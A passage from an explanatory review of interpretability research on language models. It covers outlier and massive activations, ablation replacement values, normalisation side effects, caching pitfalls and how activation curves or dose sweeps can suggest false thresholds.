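| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |

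The two models whose outlier channels have the most extreme activations lose the least accuracy when those channels are removed. This may be partly because they have the fewest outlier channels, but that can hardly explain the whole difference, since Llama-8B loses 7.4 points with only 12 outlier channels. Removing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, so the outliers do matter in the other six models.

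In most of these models, the large channels push the prediction towards very common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier channels of Pythia-12B and deleted the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7 percent of the time. When they deleted only the outliers, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens, compared with 7,504 for the intact model.

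This push towards common words is nearly constant. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", correctly or not, the outlier channels still add about 5 to the score of "the". The model predicts "States" because the other channels together add more to that word's score. In OPT-13B, by contrast, the four outlier channels' contributions to the score of the word they favour add up to almost zero. Macocco and colleagues suggest that these contributions cancel out, which may explain why the model barely changes without the channels.

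A channel can also become large before it becomes important. After 4,000 training steps, Pythia-12B had 38 outlier channels, but deleting them reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points. By the end of training it had 36, and deleting those reduced accuracy by 8.7 points.

Large channels can also distort measures of how similar two vectors are. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel called these channels "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*, a paper on how they obscure the quality of a model's representations. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors (50, 3, 0) and (50, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but without the first channel it is 0. That channel almost completely determines the score, although it has the same value in both vectors and carries no information about how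 they differ. If later weights barely use such a channel, it can dominate the similarity score while having little influence on what the model writes.

### Small values that affect grammar

A search for large activations can also miss small values that matter. SiLU turns every negative gate input into a number between about −0.28 and 0. These outputs look negligible next to massive activations in the hundreds or thousands.

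Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use negative pre-activations. They studied "Wasserstein neurons", hidden units whose gate inputs, collected over a large amount of text, have a distribution far from a bell curve. The name comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs.

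In every layer, the researchers took the 1 percent of hidden units with the greatest distance and set their negative gate inputs to zero, leaving positive inputs unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, this affects about 143 units per layer, or 4,600 in the whole model. Each unit's gate value changes by at most 0.28, but the block then multiplies that value by the up-projection, so the unit's final value can change by more.

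The grammar test was TSE, a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, as in "The author that the guards like laughs" and the same sentence with "laugh". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

A fall in grammar scores could mean that the model got worse at everything. As a control, Kong and colleagues applied the same change to the hidden units with the most ordinary distributions, adding more units until perplexity had risen by the same amount. In Llama-3.1-8B, this took 40 percent of the units in each layer.

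| TSE accuracy | Intact | 1% Wasserstein neurons | Control with matched perplexity | 1% random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

Two of the models fall almost to chance accuracy, while the control leaves their grammar intact or slightly improves it. The damage is smaller on a second grammar test, BLiMP, where Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 81.2 to 77.5 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the control.

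On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B is reversed. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowers accuracy by about 4 points on average, while the control lowers it by about 11. The contrast is much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowers accuracy more than the control does on four of the eight tests.

This is good evidence that small negative values can be important for grammar, but not that the model needs them to write coherently. Clamping 2 percent of the units per layer doubles perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B, which raises the loss by only about 0.7 nats. The large positive values of the same units matter more, since setting them to zero does more damage.

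Reversing the sign of the small values is far more harmful than removing them. When Kong and colleagues made the negative outputs of SiLU positive in 2 percent of the units, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. This is a 5.9-nat increase in loss, slightly more than removing the super weight causes in Llama-7B. No gate value moved by more than about 0.56, and every one kept its magnitude, so a measure based on magnitude alone would not detect the change.

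### Size as a way to choose candidates

Testing every channel of a large model one by one takes a lot of compute, and activation size is a useful shortcut for choosing which channels to test. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, checked how well this shortcut works. They set individual channels of the residual stream to zero after every layer in Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen-3-8B, and measured accuracy on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They then separately ranked the channels by average activation size, using different questions.

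For each subject, the 100 channels with the largest activations included on average 89 percent of the ten channels whose removal did the most damage. A random 100 would include 2 to 4 percent of them, depending on the model. Activation size therefore narrows the search considerably, though most of the 100 channels are not critical.

The order within the list is much less reliable, as the results for Qwen-3-8B show.

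| Rank by size in Qwen-3-8B | Accuracy after deleting that channel | Fall from 73.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 37.6 |
| 2 | 23.4% | 49.9 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 72.2% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 72.6% | 0.7 |

Deleting the second-largest channel does more damage than deleting the largest, and deleting the fifth-largest does almost none. These results are also evidence against a unique critical channel in this model, because deleting either of the two largest alone ruins its answers. However, the model only had to reply with a single letter, so the test doesn't show whether it could still write a coherent paragraph.

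Roh and colleagues measured accuracy on 50 questions per subject, so one question is worth 2 points and small differences mean little. They picked the most damaging of 2,304 channels in Gemma-2-2B-it on the same questions they used to score it, so some of the average fall of 14.6 points was probably luck. When they chose the largest channel in advance, on other questions, the average fall was 11.4 points, which is a fairer estimate of one channel's effect.

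The result also depends on which measure of size a researcher uses. In OLMo-1B and Phi-3-mini, following activation spikes led to weights whose removal caused a collapse. Ranking weights by their own magnitude failed in all five models where Subramanian and colleagues tried it. A ranking by average activation would also miss the negative values that Kong and colleagues clamped. A search should therefore include a random sample of ordinary activations along with the largest ones, to estimate roughly how many important components the ranking by size missed.

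## What should replace the removed value, and can the replacement itself break the model?

Once a search has produced a list of candidates, the researcher has to switch each one off. The next block needs a number in every channel, so removing a value means replacing it with another. No replacement is neutral, and the new value can itself disrupt the model.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can harm a model. It can delete information about the text that later layers need. The replacement value can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model then processes the text as if it were a different one, or enters a state that never occurred in training.

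Suppose an engineer tests a heating system by fixing the thermometer's reading at 0 °C. The heating runs at full power and the house overheats. Fixing the reading at 20 °C would do far less harm, even though it contains just as little information about the real temperature, so most of the damage in the first test came from the choice of zero.

### Five replacement values

| Replacement | How the researcher chooses it | Question it answers |
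|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always 0 | What happens if the component supplies nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average over many texts | Does the model need the component to vary? |
| Resampled | Its value on another, randomly chosen text | Does the model need the value that belongs to this text? |
| Most common ("peak") | The centre of the fullest bin in a histogram of its values | As for the mean, but suited to components whose average is a value they rarely take |
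| Optimised | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well can the model do when the component carries no information about the text? |

In GPT-2 small, Li and Janson compared all of these methods except the most common value. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They overwrote one attention head or feed-forward block at a time and measured how much this shifted the predictions from the intact model's. For the median component, the optimised constant shifted the predictions 33 percent as much as the mean did, 18 percent as much as a resampled value and 11 percent as much as zero.

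Neither zero nor the optimised constant contains information about the text, so any extra damage from zeroing must come from spoofing. For a typical component on this task, spoofing accounts for about 89 percent of the damage from zeroing.

Zeroing can also misrank components by importance. For a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names, which changes little except the information the task requires. The ranking from optimised constants correlated with this reference at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for the ranking from zeroing.

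*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) reports another comparison, in which a random half of the numbers that attention heads produce were overwritten. The table shows how often two of the tested models still predicted the next token correctly.

| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
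| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled | 26.0 to 29.9% | 17.9 to 27.0% |

The first three replacements give similar results because most of these numbers vary around zero, so their mean and most common value are also near zero. In OPT-1.3B, the differences between the three are no larger than the variation between random selections. Resampling does much worse. However, Pochinkov and colleagues took the new values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is a harsher test than taking them from ordinary text.

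No replacement value was best in every case. When 90 percent of the activations were overwritten in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero did slightly better than the mean and clearly better than the most common value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive for cutting down a model. With zeros in place of the deleted parts, the smaller model had to keep more components to perform well.

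### Which average should replace a massive activation?

These comparisons covered whole blocks, attention heads or large groups of neurons. For massive activations, the replacement value can determine the result. LLaMA-2-7B collapsed when these activations were set to zero, but not when they were set to their average.

"The average" is ambiguous, however. Channel 2533 averages about 2,557 over first tokens, but may average only about 0.8 over all the tokens of a long text. Replacing the first token's value with 0.8 is nearly the same as zeroing it. Using the channel's most common value, which is also close to zero, or a value resampled from a random position has the same problem. A researcher using any of these could report a collapse under "mean ablation" or "resampling" and wrongly conclude that the model needs the value to vary from text to text. The replacement has to come from the same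 kind of token, here the first token of other texts.

The optimised constant has the opposite weakness. It can never do more damage than the first-token average, since that average is one of the options in the optimisation. In LLaMA-2-7B the average does almost no damage, so this method would probably rank the massive activations among the least important values in the model. That ranking fairly reflects how little information they carry about the text, but it would not show that the model stops working without the constant.

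By Li and Janson's definitions, nearly all the damage from zeroing these activations is spoofing. That doesn't make the collapse an artefact, because the later layers were trained with a large constant present and depend on it. A paper should therefore report results with both zero and the first-token average as the replacement value.

### Natural values can form an unnatural state

A replacement value taken from real text can still put the model in an unrealistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They show that swapping single coordinates between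 natural states will eventually produce a state outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Massive activations are an extreme case because their channels rise together. If we copy 0.2 from an ordinary token into channel 2533 of LLaMA-2-7B but leave channel 1415 at its usual −1,507, the pair of values is far from anything the model normally produces. Replacing both channels avoids this mismatch, but the result is still unusual because nearly every text produces a spike at its first token.

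Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers still produce the same output, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is silent in normal use, because the experiment then tests that pathway rather than how the model usually works. They stress that the harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Collapse after zeroing the channel is good evidence that the model cannot tolerate a zero there, but weaker evidence that the channel does something specific for coherence.

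### How deleting one channel changes all the others

Normalisation creates the largest side effect of deleting a massive activation. Take a token's vector with 4,096 channels, one at 2,500 and the rest at 0.5. RMSNorm's divisor for this vector is

√( (2,500² + 4,095 × 0.5²) / 4,096 ) ≈ 39.1

If the researcher zeroes the large channel, the divisor becomes

√( (0² + 4,095 × 0.5²) / 4,096 ) ≈ 0.5

Every other channel therefore enters the next block about 78 times larger than before. The first two rows of the table show the result before the learned weights are applied. The other two rows show runs that separate the effect of losing the large channel from the effect of enlarging the others.

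| Run | Large channel after RMSNorm | Each of the other 4,095 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 64 | 0.013 |
| Large channel set to zero | 0 | 1.0 |
| Large channel set to zero, divisor held at 39.1 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Large channel kept at 64, the others enlarged | 64 | 1.0 |

The researcher meant to change one number but changed all 4,096. If the model then fails, the cause could be either the missing value of 64 or the enlargement of the other values.

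The rescaling directly affects only the token that carries the large value, because RMSNorm treats each token separately. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect for video models and shows that LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, behaves the same way. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean before measuring its size, but one enormous value still dominates the result.

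The effect is much milder with ordinary components, and it can hide damage instead of causing it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that ablating a component usually shrinks the vector, so normalisation amplifies what is left and partly compensates for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for one attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The remaining contributions grew on 100 percent of these tokens after zeroing, 99 percent after mean ablation and 91 percent after resampling.

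Some large channels may serve mainly to change the divisor. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, studied outlier features, which are channels that are large at most tokens, unlike massive activations. They found that RMSNorm's learned weights for these channels can be as small as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1. In the example above, such a weight would reduce the large channel from 64 to 0.38. The channel would then contribute less than the other channels combined, which have a length of 0.82, but it would still keep them small by increasing the divisor. Deleting it would raise their combined length to 64.

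Massive activations at the first token seem to contribute directly as well as through the normalisation divisor. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that normalisation turns a spike token into almost the same vector in every text, with nearly all its length in the spike channels. Attention heads compute the token's key from that vector, and in many heads the token attracts attention because of this key.

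### Holding the divisor at its original value

To separate the two routes, the researcher runs the intact model and records the divisor for every token at every normalisation step, then ablates the channel in a second run but divides by the recorded numbers, as in the third row of the table. Any damage that remains comes from losing the channel's own value, and the rest came through normalisation.

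Entropy neurons are the clearest case in which this test worked. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied hidden units in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small. Some had large output weights but hardly changed any word's score directly, and the researchers investigated how these units could affect the prediction.

The matrix that turns the final vector into word scores maps 768 channels to 50,257 scores, but about a dozen directions in the 768-channel space contribute almost nothing to those scores. Entropy neurons write nearly all their output into these directions. This makes the vector longer without favouring any word, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink together. If two words have scores of 4 and 2, softmax gives them 88 and 12 percent. Halving both scores gives 73 and 27 percent, which keeps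 the words in the same order but makes the model less confident.

Stolfo and colleagues set each unit to its mean and measured the average change in loss twice:

total effect = change in loss with the divisor free to change

direct effect = change in loss with the divisor held at its original value

share through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

For 100 randomly chosen units, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. The group also found entropy neurons in LLaMA-2-7B and several other models.

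Entropy neurons are easy to test because only one normalisation step comes after them. A massive activation in the output of LLaMA-2-7B's second layer passes through 61 normalisation steps (two in each of the next 30 layers and one at the end), so the researcher has to hold the divisor fixed at all 61.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) froze normalisation to test whether rescaling contributed to a finding about backup components in GPT-2 small. Ablating three attention heads that help the model name the right person changes its preference for that name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. With normalisation frozen, the signal that identified these backup heads became clearer, so rescaling had not produced it.

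For a massive activation, the frozen test has a serious drawback because it creates another unnatural state. RMSNorm normally gives every vector a length of 64 before the learned weights apply. With the large channel at zero and the divisor frozen at 39.1, the length is only 0.82, so the next block receives a near-zero input. That input could itself cause a collapse.

Freezing can also hide damage. A near-zero input gives the first token a near-zero key, so its attention score is also close to zero. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaMA-2-7B, scores between ordinary tokens are often negative, while those for spike tokens are slightly positive. A score of zero could therefore still be among the highest, and the first token could keep much of its attention even without its massive activation.

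If the damage disappears when the divisor is frozen, the channel may still be necessary, since the model may need it to keep the other channels small. Qiu and colleagues found some support for this by training two-billion-weight models from scratch. When they capped every residual-stream value at 100, training failed. When they also gave the attention blocks learned gates, which offer another way to rescale, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the final loss was only 0.003 higher than without the cap. This suggests the models needed a way to rescale more than they needed large values.

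Other training results are mixed. When Qiu and colleagues replaced normalisation with a function that squashes each value separately, the loss rose by 0.26. Owen and colleagues made the same kind of replacement and lost almost no accuracy, and Sun and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of 10.0 with the replacement and 10.1 without it. Models can evidently learn to work without normalisation, although this may depend on the training settings. None of these experiments shows what an already trained model needs, because each model could adapt to the replacement during training.

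### Restoring the original attention

A massive activation at the first token can influence later tokens through that token's keys, which affect how much attention it receives, and through its values, which determine what it passes on.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes pattern-preserving ablation, a method that separates the two. It records every attention share in a run of the intact model, then uses those recorded shares in a second run with the ablation. The ablated components were attention heads, and the results were similar with and without the recorded shares.

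The same method works for a massive channel. If restoring the original attention shares makes the text coherent again, the damage came from the disturbed attention pattern. If it doesn't, the model also needs something else, such as the content that the first token passes on. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that spike tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every token, so that content could matter.

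A researcher can also check the code by ablating only the first token, then restoring both its keys and its values in every later layer. All later tokens must then behave exactly as in the intact model, and any difference beyond rounding is a bug.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) shows why the attention test is worth running. Li overwrote the three channels with the largest activations at every layer, setting each to either zero or its median at that layer. The table shows the average attention the first token received.

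| Model | Share of attention, intact | Share after overwriting three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 small | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% |

All three models broke down. Their losses rose by 4.5 to 10.9 nats, whereas overwriting random channels added at most 0.18. In GPT-2 and Pythia, predictions failed even though the attention sink survived, so losing the sink cannot explain the damage there. In Llama-3-8B, the sink disappeared and attention spread from the equivalent of about 4 tokens to about 47. Restoring the original attention weights would show whether that change caused the failure.

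Li attributes the difference to the models' designs, particularly RMSNorm and the way Llama encodes positions. The experiment compared one Llama model with two older, smaller models, so it cannot separate the effects of these features from those of other differences. It also used only eight texts of 128 tokens.

Recorded attention shares only fit the text they came from, so they can't be used once the damaged model starts writing different words. To test free generation, the researcher can instead restore the first token's keys. These don't depend on later tokens, so they remain valid whatever the model writes.

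### Which layers and which tokens?

Two experiments on GPT-2 show how much it matters where an ablation is applied. The loss rose by only 0.005 nats when Owen and colleagues set the model's massive activations to zero where they first appear, but by at least 4.5 nats when Li overwrote three channels at every layer and token.

Later layers may have rebuilt the activations after the single ablation, or the model may need those channels' values at ordinary tokens. The two groups may also have altered different channels. A researcher could test these explanations by overwriting the same channels in three more ways: at the first token in every layer, at all other tokens in every layer, and at all tokens in one layer.

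Even after a single ablation, the later layers need checking. In LLaMA-2-7B, a feed-forward block near the end removes the massive activations by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. If that block still adds these values after the researcher has deleted the spike, it creates a new, negative spike. Plotting the channel's value after every layer would reveal this.

The result also depends on whether the researcher changes the channel before or after normalisation. Zeroing it in the residual stream changes the divisor, and the change carries over to every later block. Zeroing it in the normalised copy affects one block and leaves that block's other inputs as they were. Doing this in every later block comes close to the frozen test without recording any divisors, because the large value stays in the stream and keeps the divisor high.

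### Why the cache can hide an ablation

When a language model generates text, it processes the prompt once and stores every token's keys and values, for every layer, in a cache. For each new token, it computes only that token's vectors and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

Suppose a researcher gives LLaMA-2-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is" and zeroes channels 2533 and 1415 only while the model generates new tokens. The two tokens with massive activations, "Summer" and the first full stop, are in the prompt, so their keys and values were computed with those activations intact and are already cached. The ablation changes only the new tokens, which normally have no massive activations. The model may go on writing fluently, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need massive activations.

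The ablation must therefore be active while the model processes the prompt. The researcher must also start with an empty cache, since some software reuses stored keys and values when two prompts begin with the same words. Switching the cache off is slower but safer, because the model recomputes every token at each step with the ablation in place. Both methods should produce the same text, apart from small rounding differences.

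Varying when the channels are ablated can also test which of their values the model depends on. If it depends only on the massive activations in the prompt, ablating the channels only during the prompt should cause the full collapse, and ablating them only during generation should do little. If it also depends on the channels' ordinary values, ablating the channels only during generation should do damage too. The super weight is a good candidate for this comparison because it affects its channel at every token.

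Perplexity tests avoid the problem when they process the whole text in one pass with the ablation active. If an ablation sharply raises perplexity but the model still writes normally, the researcher should check the cache before interpreting the result.

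## When does an activation curve show a gate?

A channel acts as a gate if the model writes coherently when the channel's activation is above some level and fails when it is below. Setting the channel to zero tests only one value. The usual evidence for a gate is a sharp bend in a plot across layers, tokens, or the values to which researchers set the channel. Only the last kind of plot involves an intervention, and even there the bend can come from the measure rather than the model.

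### Across layers

At a spike token in LLaMA-2-7B, the activation of channel 2533 jumps to about 2,600 in the second layer, stays there for nearly thirty layers and drops back just before the end. Sun and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "rise-plateau-fall" and report it across the Llama and Qwen models they traced. On a plot, it looks like a switch turning on and then off.

But nothing has to hold the value up. After n blocks, the channel contains

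x_n = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n

where x_0 comes from the token's initial vector and f_j is the number that block j adds. Once one block has added 2,600, that term stays in the sum. Sun and colleagues found that the blocks in the middle typically add numbers 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation, so between 2.6 and 26 each. LLaMA-2-7B has 57 such blocks. If each added 26 with a random sign, the total would typically drift by about 200, or less than 8 percent. The curve is flat because almost nothing happens to the channel.

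Once one block has written a large value to a channel, the value can stay high through later blocks whether or not they use it, so a plateau in the curve doesn't show that they do. They may well use it, since the normalised copy they receive at this token consists almost entirely of the spike, but a researcher can only find out by changing that copy.

The activation falls at the end because one or a few late blocks add a value of about the same size and opposite sign. In the table, odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

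| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that create the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The cancelling block probably doesn't adjust its output to the size of the spike. Its input is normalised, which preserves the direction of the token's vector but not its length. Doubling the massive activations halfway through LLaMA-2-7B would barely change the direction, so block 62 should still subtract about 2,600 and leave about 2,600 behind. A mechanism that closed a gate would instead return the channel to normal from any level.

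A plot across layers also doesn't measure coherence. It shows the activation for one token in one run, and the curve looks much the same for any text. The spike disappears just before the model computes its word scores, so the plot even fits the opposite claim, that the model can choose a word only after the activation has been switched off.

### Across tokens and generation steps

A researcher can also record a channel's activation at every token while the model reads or writes, and compare it with the quality of the text. High activation in fluent passages and low activation in gibberish may suggest a gate, but position, a common cause or reverse causation could produce the same pattern.

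A text that falls into a loop often stays in it, so incoherent passages tend to come late. Any channel that declines with position will therefore decline along with coherence. A researcher can check for this by comparing coherent and incoherent texts at the same position, or by putting neutral text before a passage to move it from position 10 to position 500. If the channel's activation changes when the passage moves, position explains at least part of the pattern.

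The massive activation at the first token cannot depend on the text that follows, because that token can attend only to itself. Consistent with this, Mao and colleagues found nearly the same value in the gating channel of LLaMA-3.2-1B at the start of five random tokens (8.807) and at the start of ten natural sentences (8.81 on average).

The second spike in LLaMA-2-7B appears at the first full stop or line break, so it could correlate with coherence merely because prose usually contains these marks. Suppose 95 of 100 prose passages contain one, but only 20 of 100 strings of gibberish do. Then 83 percent of the 115 texts with a second spike would be coherent, compared with 6 percent of the 85 texts without one. The spike would look like a good predictor of coherence, although punctuation produces it in both kinds of text. Adding a full stop to every string of gibberish would test this explanation,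 because it should create the spike without making any of them coherent.

A channel's activation may drop because the text has already failed, since a model's output becomes part of its input. Once the model starts repeating "the the the", its later activations depend on that repetitive text. To check for this, the researcher can give the gibberish to an intact model as a prompt. If the channel drops there too, the text is enough to cause the drop. The researcher can also check when the channel changed. The model computes the first bad token from activations at earlier tokens, so a gate that caused the failure must have changed before that token appeared.

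### Changing channel 894 step by step

A dose sweep avoids these problems because the researcher sets the value. Mao and colleagues ran one on channel 894, the gating channel of LLaMA-3.2-1B. They used the ten natural sentences and overwrote the channel only at the first token, in the normalised vector that enters the spike block. In the next block, they measured the sink score, the share of attention that goes to the first token, averaged over all heads and all tokens.

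| Value of channel 894 | Sink score | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 0.89 | present |
| 8.81 (natural average) | 0.89 | present |
| 0 | about 0.89 | not shown |
| −2.5 | about 0.89 | not shown |
| −7.5 | about 0.46 | not shown |
| −25 | about 0.46 | absent |

The score drops steeply between −2.5 and −7.5, and it varies little across the ten sentences (standard deviation below 0.03). But the first token attracts as much attention when channel 894 is set to zero as it does at 8.81. The sweep therefore shows that a strongly negative value weakens the sink, but not that the sink depends on the high value.

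The drop also seems to lie outside the channel's normal range. The ordinary tokens that Mao and colleagues plot stay between about −0.8 and 1. A larger sample might include lower values, but first tokens are typically near 8.8, far from the drop. The sweep implies that a first token with an ordinary token's value, such as 0.8, would keep its sink at full strength. If so, something else must distinguish first tokens from the rest, at least for attention in the next block.

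Mao and colleagues write that the sink stays high "together with massive activations" when channel 894 is set to −2.5 or above, but they show the activations only at 25 and −25, so the measurement at zero is missing. If the massive activation remains at zero, it doesn't need a high value in channel 894. If it disappears, the sink in the next block doesn't need the massive activation. Either result would contradict part of the account in which a high value in the channel creates the massive activation, which then creates the sink.

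If channel 894 produced the spike alone and the spike grew with x², where x is the channel's value, the spike would shrink from 400 to about 100 at x = 4.4 and to almost nothing at x = 0. The sink could survive because other channels also contribute to the spike. Suppose these channels push the same hidden unit in the same direction, so that the spike grows with (x + 5)² when x is above −5, and SiLU keeps it near zero when x is below −5. Suppose also that each of the other 2,047 channels in the residual stream holds 0.2. The 5 and the 0.2 are made up for illustration.

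| Value of channel 894 | Spike | Spike as a share of the vector's length |
|---|---|---|
| 8.81 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 52 | 0.99 |
| −2.5 | 13 | 0.82 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 |

Between doses of 8.81 and 0, the spike loses 87 percent of its height, but the next block receives almost the same vector because RMSNorm rescales it. Most of the change in that vector comes at doses below −2.5. Normalisation can therefore make a smooth decline in the spike look like a plateau followed by a cliff. If this explanation is right, the trigger is a direction involving several channels, and no single channel controls it. Plotting the largest activation at every dose would test this.

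No massive activations appear at −25, which also confirms that the sign of the input matters. The simplified formula by Sun and colleagues does not account for this. In the illustration, (−25 + 5)² is about twice (8.81 + 5)², so without SiLU the spike at −25 would be larger than normal.

The sweep measured attention in one block, not what the model wrote, so even a complete collapse of the sink would not show that the text had failed. Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight destroyed the quality of the text but left attention sinks in place. A score of 0.46 is also still substantial, since the first token in a ten-token sentence would score 0.29 if each token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see.

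### Scaling the super weight

Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3 and measured average accuracy on a set of benchmark tasks, an outcome closer to language. At a factor of 0, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Above 1, it rose very slightly.

| Model | Accuracy with the original weight | Accuracy with the best larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12% | 70.51% |
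| Llama-13B | 72.39% | 72.49% |
| Llama-30B | 75.27% | 75.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05% | 74.09% |

Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as tiny but consistent. However, they chose each factor by its average accuracy on the same tasks, so part of the gain is probably luck. More importantly, tripling the weight does little harm. The spike already makes up nearly all of the first token's vector, so enlarging it barely changes what later blocks receive after normalisation, whether or not a gate is already fully open.

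The lower end of the sweep is also hard to interpret as a test of the spike. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight leaves a quarter of the massive activation, so multiplying the weight by k should give a spike of about 0.25 + 0.75k times its normal size. The sweep would then cover spikes from 25 to 250 percent of normal, without testing the model with no spike. The weight also affects all the other tokens. A steep fall between k = 0 and k = 1 would therefore show that the model depends on the weight, but not that the spike has to pass a threshold.

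### Counting neurons instead of changing a value

Qin and colleagues report "sharp phase transitions" in 21 models as the number of neurons set to zero increases. The transitions are real, because they appear in the loss as well as in perplexity. But in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the transition comes from redundancy among four neurons. It isn't direct evidence for a threshold, because it doesn't show how the model responds to a gradual change in any one of them.

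Qin and colleagues also multiplied the activations of critical neurons by several factors and found that, of these, zero did the most damage. To look for a threshold in one neuron, a researcher would set three of the four to zero and lower the fourth neuron's activation in small steps, recording the loss at each step.

### False thresholds from word choice

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring word, turns smooth changes in scores into sudden changes in output. Suppose a model is choosing between "cold" and "the" after "Winter is", and a researcher's intervention gradually lowers the difference between their scores from 3 to −1.

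| Score of "cold" minus score of "the" | Probability of "cold" | Loss on "cold" (nats) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | cold |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | cold |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | cold |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.64 | cold |
| −0.1 | 48% | 0.74 | the |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | the |

The probability and the loss change gradually, but the printed word changes abruptly when the gap crosses zero. The model then continues from a different word, so the rest of the text may change completely. A reader who saw only the output would conclude that the intervention had crossed a critical level.

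Repeating the sweep on many prompts reveals this kind of threshold. If each step lowers the gap by 1, the output flips after three steps on a prompt that starts with a gap of 3, and after six steps on one that starts with a gap of 6. A gate with a fixed threshold would instead make the text fail at about the same dose on every prompt.

Probabilities can also appear to switch abruptly when the underlying scores change linearly. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed steering, a method that adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to change what a model writes. In their simplified model, every word's score is a linear function of the size of the push. They proved that, as the push grows, most words become more likely up to a single peak and then less likely, while the total probability of the words for the intended concept follows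 an S-shaped curve. The middle of such a curve looks like a threshold when plotted over a wide range of push sizes. They confirmed their main predictions in experiments on eleven language models.

### False thresholds from the metric

Perplexity exaggerates bends because it is the exponential of the loss. If the loss rises in equal steps from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats, perplexity goes from about 7 to 55, 403, 2,981 and 22,026. The loss forms a straight line, while perplexity looks flat at first and then rises steeply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the loss itself because it is easier to interpret as steering gets stronger.

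The choice of text for computing the loss also matters. That paper computes the unaltered model's loss on text the altered model wrote. This measures how natural the text is, but a phrase that repeats endlessly is easy to predict, so a low loss doesn't guarantee coherence. A sweep should therefore also include the loss on human-written text and a direct check for repetition.

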